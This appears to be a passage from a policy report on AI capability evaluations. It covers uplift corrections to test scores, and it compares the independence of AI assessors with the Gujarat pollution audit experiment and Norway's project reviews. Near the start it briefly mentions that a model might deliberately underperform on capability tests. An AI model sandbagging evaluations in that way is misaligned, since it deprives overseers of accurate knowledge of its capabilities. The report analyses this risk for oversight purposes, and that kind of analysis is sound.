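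- OpenAI considers any single attempt to elicit a model's capabilities a lower bound, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. If a model might deliberately underperform, OpenAI's framework allows for "a conservative upper bound" instead of the measured result. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the basis of its approach.
- Google DeepMind (2025) applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical capability level. In April 2026 it added another set of levels, called "tracked capability levels", in some domains. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed them but found that the company still relied on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

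European rules don't supply a number either. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the EU code of practice, calls for "appropriate safety margins" based on how uncertain the results are. One of its sample thresholds for cyberattacks is reached when a model can solve problems that would take a human expert eight hours, with a 50% success rate. If a developer kept the eight hours but used AISI's 80% success rate, the leading models would fall far below the threshold on the small budget and far above it on the large one.

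Anthropic had a good reason to abandon a number it couldn't justify. But nobody can look up how often an AI developer's margin has been too small, whereas a ministry that adds a 57% uplift to a railway estimate can check how often past overruns exceeded 57%. The company that benefits from a narrow margin also usually sets it.

### A hypothetical correction

Suppose an institute has tested each of ten models on the same hacking tasks, once at release and again a year later with the best tools then available.

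| Model | First score | Later score | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 14% | 2 |
| B | 41% | 44% | 3 |
| C | 22% | 26% | 4 |
| D | 30% | 35% | 5 |
| E | 18% | 24% | 6 |
| F | 35% | 43% | 8 |
| G | 27% | 37% | 10 |
| H | 20% | 34% | 14 |
| I | 33% | 51% | 18 |
| J | 25% | 50% | 25 |

A new model scores 38%, and its developer must add safeguards at 50%. Eight of the ten models gained 14 points or less, so the 80th-percentile correction is 14 points. The corrected score is 38 + 14 = 52%, so the developer must add the safeguards.

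Suppose the developer may exclude models that it considers unrepresentative. It drops H because the later testers used an unusual tool, I because it was the company's first model of its kind, and J because engineers had retrained it so much that it was arguably a different model. The 80th percentile of the seven remaining gains is the sixth, 8 points. The corrected score falls to 46%, so the developer avoids the safeguards without changing any test results.

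Each excuse could be sincere. In practice, it can be unclear what counts as the same model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never completed it. The difference could count as an error in the first estimate or as the result of a new product. The institute would need to decide how to classify such differences before it saw the scores.

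Ten cases are too few to give an 80th-percentile correction an 80% chance of being enough, even if nobody removes any. If the new model's gain comes from the same distribution as the other ten, it is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking, so the chance that it will be no more than the eighth-lowest past gain is 8/11, or 73%. After the developer's exclusions, the correction equals the sixth-lowest of the original ten gains and its chance of being enough falls to 6/11, or 55%, though the developer could still call it an 80th-percentile correction.

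### Advertised scores may need the opposite correction

The same upward correction would make marketing claims less accurate. It is meant for danger assessments, where first tests tend to underestimate what a determined attacker could eventually get from a model. Customers want to know what the model will do in ordinary use, and a developer that wants sales has reason to overstate that.

Suppose a model answers 45% of questions correctly on the first try, and 60% if the grader gives credit when any of several attempts is correct. The 60% is a reasonable starting point for a danger assessment, because an attacker trying to break into a computer can see which attempt worked. It is too high for an advertisement aimed at people who ask medical questions and can't tell which of several answers is right. Adding 14 points would give 74%, even further from the 45% they would experience.

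The difference between first and best answers can be large. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam by 17.3 points, to 1.71 times the rate for first answers. A record comparing advertised scores with later results in ordinary use could show how much to subtract from the advertised scores, but it would have to be separate from the record of danger tests. Assessments commissioned by rivals or campaign groups would also need their own record, since those clients may prefer a high estimate of danger.

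### Building a usable record

The most useful record would contain pairs of danger tests on the same model. Developers would have to preserve the exact model version from the first test after they stop selling it, supply it for the second, and give access to a version without safeguards. Evaluators would have to record the tasks, tools, token budget, number of attempts and scoring rule. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores across a range of budgets, which would also let users separate the effect of a larger budget from that of better tools.

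A public body such as AISI could do the retesting and keep the full record, including confidential results, so that no developer decides which pairs to include. It would need to enter every model at its first test, before anyone knows how much the score will rise. The uplift would be too large if the body retested only models that later caused concern, and too small if developers volunteered only models that had changed little. The body would also need harder tasks in reserve for models that score close to perfect.

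Computing costs would be modest. Five attempts at each of the 71 cybersecurity tasks that McFadyen and colleagues used would cost about $3,500 per model at AISI's average price. Expert time would cost more, especially if testers retrained the models or built new tools for them. AISI already tests at several budgets and is developing ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

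Time is a harder constraint. Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommended starting with 20 to 30 past projects, but the widest comparison by McFadyen and colleagues covered only ten models. Many of those were successive versions from the same two companies, so their errors are probably related. At ten models a year, a class of 30 would take three years to fill, plus another year for the last retests. The gap between small and large budgets has been growing so quickly that the oldest pairs might be of little use by then.

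Developers could begin sooner with their own past estimates. Anthropic's policy already requires each regular risk report to review changes in safeguards and certain decisions made since the previous one. It doesn't require the reports to compare earlier capability estimates with what the same models later proved able to do. Adding that requirement would produce the first pairs of estimates and outcomes within months, though outsiders would need access to the same models to check them.

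## Taking appointment, payment and checking away from the client

An uplift corrects the number but doesn't remove the assessor's reasons to slant it. Other remedies instead change who appoints and pays the assessor, who checks the work, and who loses money if it is wrong. The best evidence for them comes from a field experiment on factory pollution in India, in which researchers randomly assigned old and new audit rules and then had the pollution measured independently.

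### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, much as AI developers do now. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

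The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. A firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report.

Audit prices suggested that the rules weren't working. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, and most of the plants made textiles. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Because the regulator didn't follow up the audits, industry went to court to have them abolished, but lost.

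### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on all 473 plants that had to have these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, 240 plants stayed under the old system, while 233 moved to a new one with four parts:

1. *Random assignment.* The researchers picked an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. *A fixed fee from a central pool.* The auditor received 45,000 rupees whatever the report said. This covered the measurements and left a small profit.
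3. *Back-checks.* Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which plants the engineers would visit.
4. *Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.* The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

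To score accuracy, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

d = (auditor's reading − back-check reading)/s,

where s is the standard deviation of the back-check readings. They averaged d over the water pollutants and over the air pollutants, then took the mean of those two averages. A score of zero meant that the readings matched on average. Errors in opposite directions could cancel, so a careless auditor might score well by luck, but an auditor who lowered every reading could not.

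Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants still under the old system. The auditors there had no warning, and the results didn't affect their pay.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest evidence of false reporting concerns dust from boiler chimneys, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% above it. In the back-checks, 19% were in that band and 59% were above the limit.

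If the bunching below the limit had an innocent cause, such as plants cleaning up just enough to comply or a regulator setting the limit at a level most plants could just meet, the back-checks would have bunched there too. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Some clean plants got no credit, probably because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one.

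Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still put 39% of the dust readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

The new system did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors, because the same firms reported more harshly under it. Duflo and colleagues looked at firms that worked under both systems, as 15 of the 34 audit firms did in 2010. Readings from the same firm were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than at plants that hired their own auditors.

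Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The effect is partly due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations.

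The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many remained over the limit. This fits how the regulator punished violations. Plants at more than ten times the limit faced closure or the loss of their electricity in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% over it. A very dirty plant therefore had much more to lose from an accurate report than a plant slightly over the limit did. If a company faces no penalty, better audits might make the reports more accurate without changing what the company does.

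### Which part of the package worked

The experiment can't show how much each of the four parts contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The researchers had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they expected some parts to fail on their own. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, back-checks would have to outweigh the business that an auditor could win by being lenient. If nobody checked the audits, an auditor could keep a higher fee or pass some of it back to the client.

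Evidence on the individual parts of the new system is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under that system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to other plants, just when the bonus for accuracy began. That suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers also reassigned auditors at the start of that year, which could explain some of the jump. Higher pay alone probably didn't make auditors more honest. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees above the old average, but taking readings instead of inventing them would have cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more.

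The experiment also doesn't show whether the new system would last. It ran for only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. The researchers assigned auditors to plants and raised the money for the central pool themselves, so nobody tested whether plants would try to influence a permanent body with those powers. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year, and the results on honesty don't cover them.

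Several conditions in Gujarat favoured the reform. The regulator could force a plant to accept an auditor it hadn't chosen. More auditors volunteered than the researchers needed, and a new auditor could learn enough about a plant in a day to measure its pollution. A second team could repeat the measurement within days, so a bonus could reward accuracy in the same year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor first has to learn a client's business, as in financial accounting. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, but they call these figures far from definitive.

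Back-checks also depend on who draws the sample. American water companies must inspect a random sample of the pipes they have recorded as lead-free, but *Don't look now* (2026), a study of lead-pipe funding, points out that each company draws its own sample and nobody outside can reproduce the draw. If 100 of a company's 1,000 such pipes are in fact lead, a random sample of 20 will miss all the lead pipes about 12% of the time. A company that secretly kept redrawing would therefore need about eight tries, on average, to get a sample with no lead pipes. A company that can't get into a property is also allowed to substitute another address, which gives it a way to avoid one it would rather not inspect.

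*Don't look now* proposes a cheap solution. Each company first files a checksum of its list of pipes, a short code that would reveal any later change to the list. The regulator then publishes a random number that neither side could have chosen, and a fixed formula uses that number to select a sample of pipes from the list. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and the company still does the digging.

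### Norway's outside reviewers

Random assignment is harder when each project is a unique tunnel or railway and few firms can review it. Norway has used a less radical version since 2000, after a government study found that 8 of 11 large public projects went over budget. Outside consultants now review most large state projects twice.

The first review, QA1, comes before the Cabinet chooses a concept, such as a bridge instead of a ferry. The second, QA2, comes before Parliament approves the money. According to *The quality assurance scheme*, a page from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), both are compulsory for most projects above 1 billion kroner, or 300 million for digital projects. Oil and gas projects and state-owned companies responsible for their own investments are exempt.

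The agency that wants to build the project doesn't choose the reviewer. The Ministry of Finance has a framework agreement with seven groups of consultants, and one of them has to do each review. The ministry responsible for the project, such as the transport ministry for a road, buys the review in cooperation with the Ministry of Finance. A firm that has already worked on a project can't review it. This separates the reviewer from the agency, but less completely than in Gujarat, because a transport ministry may want the road as much as its agency does. The Ministry of Finance helps balance this, since it has to fund the project.

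At QA2 the consultants make their own estimate of how likely the project is to stay within a given cost. It has a 50% chance of costing no more than the *P50* figure and an 85% chance of costing no more than *P85*. Parliament usually approves a budget slightly below P85, after subtracting the value of features that the agency could drop if costs rose. The agency normally gets only P50 to work with and needs the ministry's consent to spend more.

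Suppose a tunnel's P50 is 2.0 billion kroner, its P85 is 2.4 billion, and the agency could save 0.1 billion by simplifying the ventilation buildings. Parliament would approve 2.3 billion, the agency would manage the project with 2.0 billion, and the ministry would control the other 0.3 billion. This addresses one weakness of British-style uplifts, which is that a project team may spend an allowance just because it has one.

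### Did Norwegian projects stay within budget?

*State of Norwegian Projects* (Klakegg, 2025) reports that 74% of reviewed projects cost less than their budget, and that the average final cost was 4.8% below budget and 4.4% above P50. That is a much better record than in Flyvbjerg's international data, where 86% of projects overran, but those projects didn't have budgets designed to be sufficient 85% of the time.

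The Norwegian estimates still look slightly optimistic when measured against their own probabilities. Welde and Klakegg (2022), in *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance*, found overruns in about a quarter of 96 projects, or about 24. If every budget had been an accurate P85, there would have been about 14. Parliament sets budgets a little below P85, which probably explains some of the difference.

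*The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015) compared large road projects before and after the reviews began.

| | Before (18 projects) | After (22 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Average final cost compared with estimate | 13% above | 11% below |
| Projects that cost more than estimated | 72% | 27% |
| Projects that cost less than estimated | 22% | 68% |

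Overruns clearly fell, but the estimates didn't become much more accurate, because they went from too low to too high. Odeck and colleagues think the road authorities began inflating their estimates to avoid overruns. The consultants' own estimates were only about 3% too high on average. Some surplus is intended, since a P85 budget should usually leave money unspent. *Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects*, a comparison of Norway and Sweden, likewise concludes that Norway avoids overruns largely by raising budgets in anticipation of higher costs.

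It is also unclear how much outside review contributed to the change. Overruns stayed about the same on small road projects, which consultants didn't review, and this suggests that review helped. But estimates also seem to have improved for fairly large projects that fell below the threshold for review. Odeck and colleagues suggest that good practice spread from the reviewed projects. Another possibility is that all large projects benefited from the probability-based estimates that the road administration had started using in the mid-1990s. Sweden has no comparable outside review, yet final costs there have also been close, on average, to the estimates made when projects were approved.

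Most of this research comes from people connected with Concept, a research programme at NTNU funded by the Ministry of Finance, which also runs the review scheme. The client for the reviews therefore also funds much of the evidence that they work. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and Concept's researchers have published some of the most damaging evidence about the scheme.

### Costs that rise before the review

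The damaging evidence concerns the years before QA2. A project can finish on budget if its estimate has already doubled by the time Parliament sets the budget. Welde, Aass and Haaskjold (2025), in *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase*, summarise an earlier study of Norwegian roads that measured final costs from different starting points:

| Starting point | Projects | Average increase to final cost |
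|---|---|---|
| First description to Parliament | 15 | 53% |
| Priority in the national transport plan | 21 | 38% |
| Approved target for the agency | 31 | 1% |

The three groups contain different numbers of projects, so the rows aren't exactly comparable. Even so, someone who looked only at the last row would think Norway had almost eliminated cost growth.

Adding QA1 didn't solve the problem at first. In 27 projects that had passed both reviews, estimated costs rose by an average of 43% between the first and the second, after adjusting for inflation. By the second review, a project may have local supporters, detailed plans and a place in the national programme, and politicians may find it hard to cancel even if the new estimate is honest.

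In 2017 the Ministry of Finance therefore began requiring a cost target for the period before QA2 and a log of every change to the project. Welde and colleagues examined 20 projects under these rules and found that estimates averaged only 3% above target at the end of the period. Interviewees said the target had made them more disciplined. But a project's owners set the target some time after the Cabinet chooses a concept, so any increase in between doesn't count. The logs also often didn't record who had decided on a change or what it would cost.

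Some projects are largely decided before they reach the reviewers. In the larger cities, local and national politicians negotiate packages of roads, railways and cycle paths, along with the tolls that will help pay for them. Each large project in the package still needs a review, but a finding that one road is poor value may threaten the whole deal.

The Norwegian scheme works best when Parliament needs a budget, because an agency can't get its money without going through the review. It also helps that reviewers make their own estimates instead of just commenting on the agency's. In defence projects, FFI's *External quality assurance of defence investment projects* found that outside reviewers consistently saw more uncertainty than the project teams did. The reviews have less influence earlier, when an estimate can win support for a project before anyone outside has examined the estimate.

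### Making forecasters pay for bad forecasts

Flyvbjerg has proposed much harsher incentives. In December 2012, he called for penalties for consultants whose forecasts were "significantly inaccurate and misleading", according to *Punish consultants for faulty forecasts, says project expert* (Forster, 2012). He said clients should ask for their money back and sometimes sue, and professional bodies should punish or expel members who break their codes of ethics. He also said criminal penalties might be justified in a few cases of foreseeable deception, according to HPAC's *‘Majority of Forecasters Are Fools or Liars,’ Project-Management Expert Says in Paper*. He hoped the prospect of a penalty would make forecasters and decision-makers look harder for obstacles before a project starts.

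The client often wanted the misleading forecast. A promoter who secured a loan with an inflated traffic figure has no reason to sue the forecaster, at least while the promoter is solvent. In the Clem7 tunnel case, the claims came from investors and from receivers who had taken over the bankrupt client. Liability can deter misleading forecasts only if people who rely on a forecast without commissioning it can sue.

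Forecasters also object that they don't control all the inputs to a forecast. A planner quoted in TransportXtra's *Input data a key source of error in transport project forecasts* said consultants often depend on unit costs, growth rates and policy assumptions that other people supply. This is a good argument against punishing every large error, but it is less convincing when the consultant knows the client's assumptions are unrealistic and signs the report anyway.

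The more serious objection is that liability can make honest assessors defensive. Suppose a forecaster has to pay *a* for every vehicle by which a traffic forecast turns out too high, and *b* for every vehicle by which it turns out too low. The forecast *q* that minimises the expected penalty satisfies

P(actual traffic ≤ q) = b/(a + b).

If the two penalties are equal, the forecaster does best by giving the median. If the penalty for overestimates is nine times the penalty for underestimates, the best choice is a figure that traffic has a 90% chance of exceeding. A lender might welcome that caution, but a ministry that used such forecasts to choose roads would reject some that were worth building. The Norwegian road authorities' high estimates may be a mild case of the same bias, since overruns embarrass an agency more than savings do.

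Large penalties could also drive careful firms out of business. Suppose a firm charges £300,000 for a forecast and, even if it is careful, has a 1% chance of losing a £100 million lawsuit. Its expected loss is £1 million, more than three times its fee. It would have to charge far more, buy insurance or stop forecasting. A firm with few assets could keep charging the old price, because it would go bankrupt before paying the damages. Liability is therefore more workable if damages are capped, firms have to carry insurance, and the law punishes concealment or carelessness instead of honest error. To tell these apart, courts need evidence of what the forecaster knew, such as the internal emails in the Clem7 case.

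### Track records and shared overruns

Publishing forecasters' track records would be a gentler penalty than taking them to court. If users could see how each forecaster's past estimates had turned out, they might give more work to the accurate ones. Flyvbjerg and Welde have both recommended that governments routinely compare forecasts with results. Duflo and colleagues found some signs that auditors known for accuracy charged more, even in Gujarat's badly functioning audit market.

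A forecaster needs many finished projects to establish a track record. If a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, an average bias of 20 points becomes clear only after about 16 projects, when the standard error has fallen to 40/√16 = 10 points. For a firm that forecasts one railway a year, that could take two decades or more, and the people who made the first forecasts might have left by then. Track records are more useful for frequent, quickly checked work such as pollution readings.

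A published track record can make things worse if the client still chooses the forecaster, because it would help a promoter like the toll-road company described earlier find the most optimistic one. Publishing track records therefore works better if users choose the forecaster or refuse to rely on anyone with a poor record.

The remaining option is to make the sponsor pay part of any overrun, as Flyvbjerg recommended for British local authorities. The share has to be large enough to matter. Suppose a tram line is worth £50 million to a city after the city has paid its agreed contribution. An honest estimate has a 50% chance of approval, while one that hides £40 million of costs has a 70% chance. If the city pays a share *s* of the overrun, its expected gain is

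- 0.5 × 50 = £25 million with the honest estimate;
- 0.7 × (50 − 40s) = £(35 − 28s) million with the false one.

Honesty pays better only if *s* is above about 36%, so a rule that made the city pay a quarter of the overrun would cost it money without removing the temptation to be dishonest.

Cost sharing fails, even when the city's share is large, if the government rescues the city when the bill arrives or if the politician who approved the estimate has left office by then. It also has little effect on a private project company that will be bankrupt anyway. It works best when the sponsor will still be able to pay at the end of construction and the government is willing to let it pay.

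## Independence rules for AI assessors, matched to the ways clients exert influence

The factories in Gujarat accepted auditors who were chosen at random, paid a fixed fee from a common pool and checked by a second team. No AI developer has to accept the same arrangement. Parts of it exist separately for AI in a voluntary standard, an open letter, European law and a few American bills, but each removes only part of the client's influence.

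### The assessors' own standard

The most detailed rules come from assessors. Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues wrote *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (2025) for the AI Evaluator Forum, the group of research organisations behind the open letter on embedded assessors. As Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise it, AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation:

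- *Access.* The assessor can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can examine its internals.
- *Resources.* The assessor has enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to do so thoroughly.
- *Control.* The assessor decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results.
- *Transparency.* The assessor explains its methods to readers.

AEF-1 also has two rules on independence. Section 2.2 excludes any assessor over which the developer exercised "organizational or financial control". Section 2.4 only requires the assessor to disclose potential conflicts of interest to readers, and a checklist covers particular ones, such as a competitor's shareholding in the assessor.

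METR used the standard for its May 2026 report on four developers, and the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI, has endorsed the standard's key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

The open letter came out on 18 September 2026, after several company leaders had called for embedded assessors. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

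1. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern an assessor or do other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. The assessor keeps full editorial control.
2. Each company should embed several assessors with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
3. Assessors should be able to publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and to speak to the board without a filter. Redactions should expire, and should protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
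4. Companies should not retaliate against an assessor for unflattering conclusions, and its funding should survive such conclusions.
5. Assessors should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments.

The letter is stricter than AEF-1 on ownership, and it covers retaliation and direct access to the board, but it isn't binding. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as one of its evaluators in October 2026, which already looks hard to reconcile with the first condition because the two companies had announced a multi-year commercial partnership in December 2025. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates. A consultancy that earns money by helping customers use Claude could meet that test and still want Claude to look safe.

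### Loopholes in the conflict rules

After Bak-Coleman published his first article on who funds the AI Evaluator Forum's members, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he compares AEF-1 with conflict-of-interest rules in medicine and other sciences and finds several loopholes in it.

One gap in the AEF-1 checklist concerns timing. Its employment question covers only people who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the developer last month or is weighing a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that a METR researcher who had recently worked at OpenAI contributed to a report assessing OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't show the earlier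 job. A co-author of a report on GPT-4o by the assessor Transluce had previously consulted for OpenAI.

His third example, METR's work at Anthropic, partly supports the standard. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment but still disclosed that one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic. The general duty to disclose covered a conflict that the checklist missed, but only because METR thought it worth mentioning.

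Another loophole is that Section 2.2 stops a developer from controlling its own assessor but wouldn't stop it from controlling a competitor's. Anthropic could control an assessor of OpenAI, for example. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI chose it as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. The letter's ban on ownership or governance by *any* frontier AI company would close most of this gap, but would probably still allow a small shareholding. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their clinical guidelines. A panellist with ties to a competing drug's maker may join the discussion but not vote on recommendations that affect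 it.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with an assessor's hope of being invited back, and that it lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Donors could easily disclose these stakes, but removing them would be hard. The Next Web, reporting on the large AI safety funder Coefficient Giving, observed that money for AI safety work comes from the same few companies, through founders' shares, employees' shares or company budgets.

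Most of his remedies would be easy to adopt. A 48-month look-back, for example, would require little more of an assessor than an extra line on a form. But the remedies would mainly produce more disclosure, which may achieve little. In Gujarat, false readings were common even though everyone knew that the factories chose and paid their auditors.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues made a more ambitious proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). Outside auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. Audits would cover the whole company, including models that only its staff use, because a model can do harm before anyone outside has access to it.

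Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits on four AI Assurance Levels. At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-2 requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of risk across the company. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers, and say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

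The levels would help readers who otherwise know only that "a third party" looked at a model. They also show how much today's audits depend on the developer's honesty, since a developer willing to deceive its auditor could still pass an audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2.

Brundage and colleagues propose conflict-of-interest rules that go further than AEF-1. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving from the industry to audit roles or back. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor. The proposal also includes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American listed companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and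 Transluce. That is a reason to check their estimate of how much auditing is needed, although several of the proposed rules would restrict those organisations too.

### Who appoints the assessor

European law comes closest to taking this choice away from developers, but only in some cases. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but allows them to do so internally. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, also requires them to bring in qualified, independent outsiders, with two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed for the same risk. It can also do so if it searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides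 whether the risk is acceptable.

The developer searches for evaluators and is the first to judge whether either exception applies. The code therefore makes outside evaluation much more likely but doesn't change who picks the evaluator. Who counts as qualified and independent is also still unsettled. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop the AI Office held on that question.

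The Commission's own powers are stronger. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to test a general-purpose model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when a developer's documents aren't enough to show whether it is complying or when the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the nearest thing in AI to an assessor the client can't refuse. But the Commission decides case by case when to use these powers, whereas Gujarat's reform covered every audit in the new system.

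No American law grants such a power. A 2025 California law requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by 4 December 2026.

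- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would let the government block dangerous models but wouldn't set binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

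Elsewhere, companies mostly assess themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions, of which 90 provided for self-assessment and 30 allowed independent third-party assessment, with some offering both. The provisions for independent assessment were concentrated in financial supervision and data protection, where regulators already routinely required it.

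The case for government testers is partly that they don't need the client to appoint them, because a law can give them access that a private firm has to negotiate. Governments also have secret knowledge about weapons that private assessors lack. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied audits in nine other regimes and recommended that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those needing access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could handle governance, security and ordinary query-based testing. The paper suggested that a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States might need hundreds of staff.

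A government tester that relies on developers' voluntary cooperation loses most of these advantages, as Britain's institute found when it missed testing several models in September 2026. The SAFE AI draft would stop developers from turning testers away, but the government would still have its own interest in the result, so a second opinion from outside government would remain useful.

### Who pays, and who can expect more work

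Two proposals would stop clients from paying their assessors directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pool money in an AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the first contributors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund assessors.

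Pooling developers' payments reduces the threat of lost income but doesn't end it. Suppose five developers each pay a different assessor $4 million a year, and one assessor writes a harsh report about its client. Under direct payment, the client can hire someone else, and the assessor loses $4 million. If the developers instead pay into a shared fund that supports all five assessors equally, the client can still stop contributing, but the loss is split five ways, so the assessor loses $0.8 million. It would lose nothing if contributions were compulsory.

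Who manages the fund matters as much as its size. The Frontier Model Forum is the developers' own industry body, so if it also decided which assessors to fund, the developers could choose assessors together, as each now does alone. Gujarat's pool was used together with random assignment and back-checks, and the factories had no authority over its organisers.

A pool also does nothing about access, and even METR depends on developers for that. METR also accepts free computing credits, which fall between a fee and a grant. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as infrastructure that the assessor controls for the funded period, but count a provider's credits as only partial control. A developer can withdraw credits without having to give a reason.

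The prospect of a much larger payment can arise during an assessment. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But a cooling-off rule that applies only to individual employees would not cover an offer to buy the whole assessor. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI resembles contract work anyway, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

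Protection against retaliation, the letter's fourth condition, would help most against open threats. It is much harder to show that a developer declined to renew an invitation because of an assessor's conclusions, since the developer can always say it wanted different expertise. A rule that gave assessors access for a fixed number of years, and required a third party's consent to end it early, would deal with that excuse, but the developer would still decide whether to renew.

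### Test conditions and publication

The EU code limits developers' control over the test more than their control over who conducts it. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model version most capable of causing the risk in question, to that version's written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators with this access are much less likely to mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

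The Commission may get still more access. The AI Act mentions programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. Draft rules spell this out to cover the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the systems that host it, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The institute, a campaign group, welcomed the draft in April 2026, partly because it would prevent long legal battles over what the Act allows.

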